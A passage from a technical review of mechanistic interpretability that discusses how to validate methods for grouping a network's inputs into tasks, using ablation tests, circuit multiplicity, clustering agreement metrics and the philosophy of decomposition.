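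### Known answers and repeated runs

Researchers can test a method on a toy network for which they already know the correct answer. In multitask sparse parity, Michaud and colleagues found that gradients were more alike within a subtask than between subtasks, but their clusters gave the wrong distribution of subtask sizes. The parameter-decomposition methods recovered most of the intended parts of several toy networks. Passing such a test is weaker evidence for a method than failing is against it, because the designer of a toy problem usually makes the tasks separate, and the tasks in ordinary text may not be.

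To compare a grouping with the known answer, or with the grouping from another run, researchers can count pairs of examples. Of $N$ pairs in all, suppose one grouping puts $p$ pairs together, the other puts $q$ together, and both put the same $a$ together. The adjusted Rand index is

$$\frac{a-pq/N}{(p+q)/2-pq/N}.$$

The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. If one run groups six examples as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, then $p=6$, $q=7$, $a=4$ and $N=15$. The index is 1.2/3.7, or 0.32, although only example 3 changes groups.

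Repeating the clustering on the same network with a new seed tests whether the algorithm gives stable results. Low agreement between the groupings from two separately trained networks is harder to interpret, because the networks may have learned different groups. The number of clusters can also vary without the groupings conflicting. Rai and colleagues got between 6 and 12 clusters for the same GPT-2 prompts, depending on the clustering algorithm. That would be fine if the 12 clusters were subdivisions of the 6, but a bad sign if they combined prompts from different ones.

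A useful grouping has to be stable, but stability is easy to get. Sorting sentences by length gives the same groups every time.

### Comparison with other groupings

The usual baseline is random groups of the same sizes as the clusters. DCD-Cluster clearly beat this baseline when separating different tasks, but beat it much less reliably when separating versions of one task. A harder baseline would group the inputs by their wording or by the token the model predicts. Researchers could also run the whole method on a copy of the network with random weights. If the clusters hardly changed, they would come from the text rather than anything the network had learned.

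Agreement between two methods is better evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Gradients and susceptibilities both depend on which token actually came next, so they could agree on a group for that reason alone. The division between ABBA and BABA sentences in GPT-2 small has stronger support because it appeared in faithfulness scores, traced signals and clusters of attribution scores.

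Two methods can score components differently and still group the inputs the same way. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary derivative with one that follows special rules for passing credit back through each layer. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For a task decomposition, comparing the groups of inputs that each method produces would be more relevant.

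### Removing one group's components

Suppose a method has found groups A and B. Researchers choose the components that matter most to each group, remove each set in turn, and measure the loss on new examples. If the loss was 1.0 on both groups beforehand, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| After removing A's components | 3.0 | 1.1 |
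| After removing B's components | 1.2 | 2.8 |

This pattern supports the grouping, because each set of components matters a lot for its own group and little for the other. If all four losses were about 3, that would count against the grouping, because it would suggest that both groups depend on the same components or that the removals broke something the network uses for all text.

Other patterns are less clear. If removing B's components raised the loss to 2.9 on A and 2.8 on B, while removing A's components still hurt only A, then A would seem to use B's mechanism plus something of its own. If either removal raised the loss to 3.0 on A and 1.2 on B, A would probably just be easier to disrupt than B. Comparing the numbers down each column, rather than along each row, helps avoid mistaking this for evidence that A has its own mechanism.

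The test also needs a control, because researchers chose A's components for their effect on A. Researchers could split one group in half at random, choose components for each half, and repeat the test. Any gap between the halves comes from choosing the components this way.

Li and Subramani ran a large version of this test on six tasks that people had chosen. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these lists, removed it, and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task A when they remove task B's circuit. With $m$ tasks, the specificity gap is

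$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

They also measured consistency, as the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, they compared three kinds of component:

| Components | Number in the model | Consistency | Average specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 234 | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
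| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 425,984 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Even addition and school science questions fail the test of selective damage when the components removed are whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are probably too large for the test to be informative. Removing only the components specific to one task helped just in the case of addition, where it eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

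Neurons and features pass the test for most tasks, but their low consistency could mean either that each example has its own mechanism or that the researcher-defined task contains a few groups of examples, each with a shared mechanism. If a task had three equally common mechanisms with no neurons in common, each of their neurons would appear in a third of the examples. None would reach the threshold of one half, so the measured consistency would be zero. Clustering the examples before looking for shared neurons would distinguish the two explanations.

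IOI was an exception to the selective damage. In Gemma-2-2B, 256 features recurred in at least half of the IOI examples, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But removing each sentence's most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the right name differ between examples. Grouping IOI sentences by their shared features might therefore recover the researchers' templates, and grouping them by the features that determine the answer might separate them by name. Neither grouping would reveal a common way of choosing between two names.

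These results come from models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. They held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

### Predicting the effects of training

If a network uses the same mechanism for two inputs, training that changes the mechanism for one should also affect its output on the other. Researchers could train the network briefly on some examples from a group and check whether its outputs change more on the rest of the group than on outside examples that are equally similar to the training examples.

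This is a weak test of clusters that come from gradients. When training takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g_x$ of example $x$, the loss on another example $z$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,g_x\cdot g_z.$$

Michaud and colleagues used this same similarity for clustering, apart from the lengths of the gradients. A correct prediction after one step would therefore mostly repeat the information used to form the groups. The test becomes informative after many steps, or for groups derived from attribution scores or parameter components.

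The choice of what to train the network to do also matters, because ordinary fine-tuning can help with many tasks at once, and an unusual change would be easier to track. Researchers could train GPT-2 small to give the wrong name on some ABBA sentences, then test whether it also does so on other ABBA sentences, on BABA sentences and on the passive sentences. If the change spread equally to all three, the division between ABBA and BABA would be of little use for predicting generalisation, even if the signals inside the network differ. Rai and colleagues tested their clusters by the faithfulness of their circuits, which doesn't show whether the clusters predict generalisation.

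### Several circuits for one task

Grouping inputs by their circuits assumes that each input has a single circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) challenges this. The researchers searched GPT-2 small for a small set of connections that could do IOI with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both scored the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit, which is only about twice the overlap expected from random sets of the same sizes.

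In a series of 20 searches, the circuits had about 930 connections each and an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points had only 20 connections in common.

Although each circuit works in isolation, the two may not be independent routes to the answer, and the network may not normally rely on both. When the researchers removed the first circuit's connections from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. If the second circuit were a complete alternative, the network should have been able to use it. Perhaps the few shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network interferes.

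The smallest circuit gives a clearer reason for caution. It ranks the right name above the wrong one 86.7% of the time with only three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7 (the copy suppression head), and from the head to the output. Since nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers each name's logit according to how often the name appears. "John" appears twice, so its logit falls more than that of "Mary". If this is right, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, while in the full model the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and lowers the right answer's logit.

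The choice of inputs also affects which connections look essential. When the researchers prohibited all three connections, none of their searches on the full IOI dataset found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy, but separate searches on ABBA and BABA sentences did find good circuits. This fits the other evidence that GPT-2 small treats the two orders differently, but a simpler explanation is that a circuit for one order doesn't need to detect repetition, because the answer is always the first name in an ABBA sentence and the second in a BABA sentence.

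A stricter criterion reduces the variety of circuits. Edge Pruning, a search method, found IOI circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to get the task right, but by at least 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of pretrained models, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This gives some support to clustering only confident predictions.

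When grouping inputs by their circuits, it matters whether different circuits do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits that differed in structure but did the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied researchers' analysis choices and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A difference in structure is therefore poor evidence of whether two circuits do the same computation. Researchers who search for a separate circuit for every input should first measure how much the circuits differ across repeated searches on the same input. They should then use a transfer test to confirm any larger difference between inputs.

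Attribution scores, which DCD-Cluster uses to form its groups, can also depend on incidental details. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that EAP ranked different connections highest when only the names in IOI prompts were changed.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They removed every possible set of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, 45,543 in total.

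They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values. Changing those neurons had to affect the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test in the same network, in a total of 159 different places.

The choice of algorithm can change which inputs belong together. Here are two ways to compute the XOR of two bits, $a$ and $b$. One computes "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. The other computes "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$", and outputs 1 if either is true.

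| Input ($a$, $b$) | $a$ or $b$; $a$ and $b$ | $a$ but not $b$; $b$ but not $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1; 0 | 0; 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1; 1 | 0; 0 |

The intermediate values in the middle column group (0, 1) with (1, 0) and keep the other two inputs separate. Those in the last column group (0, 0) with (1, 1) and keep (0, 1) and (1, 0) separate. If a network fits both algorithms equally well, the usual tests can't determine which grouping belongs to the network.

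As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number. That gives some hope for language models, which learn a great many tasks, but the number stopped falling significantly after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also say that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

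The networks were tiny, and the count includes interpretations that a stricter standard might exclude. Still, the problem may not disappear in large models. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Human labels as the answer key

Researchers often judge a clustering method by whether it recovers tasks that people have already labelled. This is circular if the purpose is to find out whether the network uses those tasks. A match could mean that the method found the network's groups and people had guessed them correctly, or that the method and the people both grouped inputs by their wording. If the clusters don't match the labels, the method could have failed, or it could have found the network's groups and shown that the labels were wrong about them.

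The check is useful when there is little doubt about the answer. If a method put addition prompts and IOI sentences in the same cluster, we would have good reason to distrust the method, because the circuit for each task fails on the other. When Rai and colleagues moved to versions of a single task, they compared their clusters with the results of the transfer experiment and didn't treat either as the truth. But they fixed the number of clusters in advance, which reintroduced the human categories.

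Human answer keys can have errors too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs experiments on attention heads and then groups heads with the same function. They first compared its results with published ones. One head in Pythia-160M had the published label "previous token head", but in ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Agreement with published results also might not have come from the experiments, because the language model behind the agent could recite the IOI circuit from memory.

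They then tried a test that needs no labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They scored groups by whether heads were closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. So the published groups have some support besides their proposers' judgment.

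Haklay and colleagues grouped heads rather than inputs, but one could test groups of inputs in a similar way. If two prompts share a mechanism, one should be able to move an intermediate result from one prompt to the other and predict the new answer, as Variengien and Winsor did with questions about stories. Labels that a person or a language model writes after the clustering are a weaker check, because they favour groups that people can describe, and a network could well use a category that has no simple description.

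### How fine the groups should be

A grouping can be real and still be too coarse or too fine for some uses. Statistical rules such as the gap statistic choose a number of groups, but the choice can depend on how much data there is. Suppose we want to predict how the loss on a new example will change when we remove some component, and we use the average change for its group. If $v$ is the variance within each group and $n$ is the number of examples we have measured in it, the expected squared error is

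$$v\left(1+\frac1n\right).$$

Finer groups usually have a smaller $v$, but they also have a smaller $n$. In this invented case, two groups capture most of the variation:

| Number of groups | Variance within a group | Error with 100 examples | Error with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.04 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.90 |

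For the same network, the best number of groups is two with 100 examples but at least 50 with 10,000, so a single best number would reflect the amount of data as much as the network. The large improvement from one group to two appears with either amount of data, which makes it better evidence of a division in the network. Researchers could report the error for a range of group counts, so that readers can see where adding groups stops reducing it much.

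### The case for one correct decomposition

The phrase "the network's own tasks" suggests that there is one correct grouping, which researchers either find or fail to find. The argument for this might go as follows:

1. On any input, a trained network carries out one definite computation.
2. There is one correct way to divide that computation into parts.
3. Two inputs belong to the same task exactly when the network uses the same parts for both, in the same way.
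4. Sorting inputs by this rule gives definite groups.
5. Therefore, the network has one correct task decomposition, whatever researchers happen to be interested in.

The first premise is true because the weights and the input determine every activation. The second is a problem because the same activations can be divided in many ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one can rewrite a circuit's internal values in a different basis, adjust the functions that use them, and get another equally faithful circuit.

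A change of basis can also change the groups. For example, a layer might compute two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, where the output depends only on $h_1$ for some inputs and only on $h_2$ for others, so there seem to be two tasks. If we instead describe the layer by $s=h_1+h_2$ and $d=h_1-h_2$, then $h_1=(s+d)/2$ and $h_2=(s-d)/2$. The output now depends on both $s$ and $d$ for every input, so there seems to be one task.

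One possible criterion is that the correct parts are those that give the simplest account. By this criterion, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are preferable because each input needs only one of them. Parameter decomposition relies on this idea, and it found a stable number of pieces in a language model, which is some evidence that the network limits the choice of parts. But simplicity can be measured in several ways, and these measures may disagree.

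The third premise matches how most people in the field talk about mechanisms. But it needs a standard for what counts as "in the same way", since no two different inputs produce exactly the same activations.

Gradual differences cause problems for the fourth premise. In Qwen's circuits for entity binding, the overlap falls steadily with the distance between boxes. If two positions count as the same task when their overlap is at least 0.5, then each position is the same task as the next, but the first isn't the same task as the last, so the rule can't produce separate groups. The defender could drop groups and say that the correct decomposition is the whole table of similarities. That is reasonable, but it leaves researchers to choose where to draw boundaries.

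Nested groups are less of a problem, because they rule out a single correct partition of tasks but not a single correct hierarchy. In one of Rai and colleagues' experiments on Llama, a circuit from a cluster of sums with three numbers also worked on sums with two, while the circuit for sums with two numbers worked only on those. A flat list of tasks would misdescribe this, but a hierarchy could include both the shared mechanism and the extra step.

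The premises therefore do not fully support the conclusion. The strongest objection is the dependence on components, because it affects the similarities themselves as well as the boundaries researchers draw from them.

### Decompositions for a purpose

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the search for a single true decomposition. It points out that biologists explain the same organism through organs, cells and molecules. A neuron's firing can be a step in one mechanism and is itself produced by another, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain or change. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

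For neural networks, this would mean choosing the test to suit the purpose. Removing a dangerous capability requires groups that pass the test of selective damage, while working out how far a correction will spread requires groups that predict the effects of training. The two sets of groups may not be the same.

Some groupings are still better than others, because once researchers have chosen a purpose and a test, the result depends on the network. If removing the supposed components of one group damages everything else just as much, the grouping is wrong for that purpose, even if it looks natural. If the same groups kept passing tests for different purposes, researchers could reasonably call them the network's own, even without proof that no other decomposition was possible.

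The view is less helpful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. A monitor meant to detect unfamiliar mechanisms can't rely on groups that suit a familiar purpose. This is probably the best reason to keep looking for groups that don't depend on one narrow aim. Williams and colleagues could reply that detecting unfamiliar mechanisms is also a purpose, and that researchers can compare decompositions by how often they reveal mechanisms planted in a test network.

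### Researcher-defined tasks as experiments

Tasks such as IOI are still useful because researchers write the inputs themselves, so they know the right answers, have a matching reference sentence for each prompt, and can change one thing at a time. Ordinary text offers none of these advantages. If two clusters of web passages differ in subject, length and grammar, it is hard to tell which difference the network responds to.

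For example, Wang and colleagues included sentences in both ABBA and BABA order in their dataset, so later researchers could compare sentences that differed in little else. They might never have noticed the division between the two in a sample of web text, where such sentences are rare and differ in many other ways.

Researchers can therefore use a task they defined to test the network's groups, even if the task is not one of those groups. Clustering can suggest where a boundary between groups might lie, and researchers can then write sentences on either side of it. For instance, IOI prompts that put "Person" before a name, or that end in "to" and require a letter, would show whether the letters or the different last word prevented transfer.
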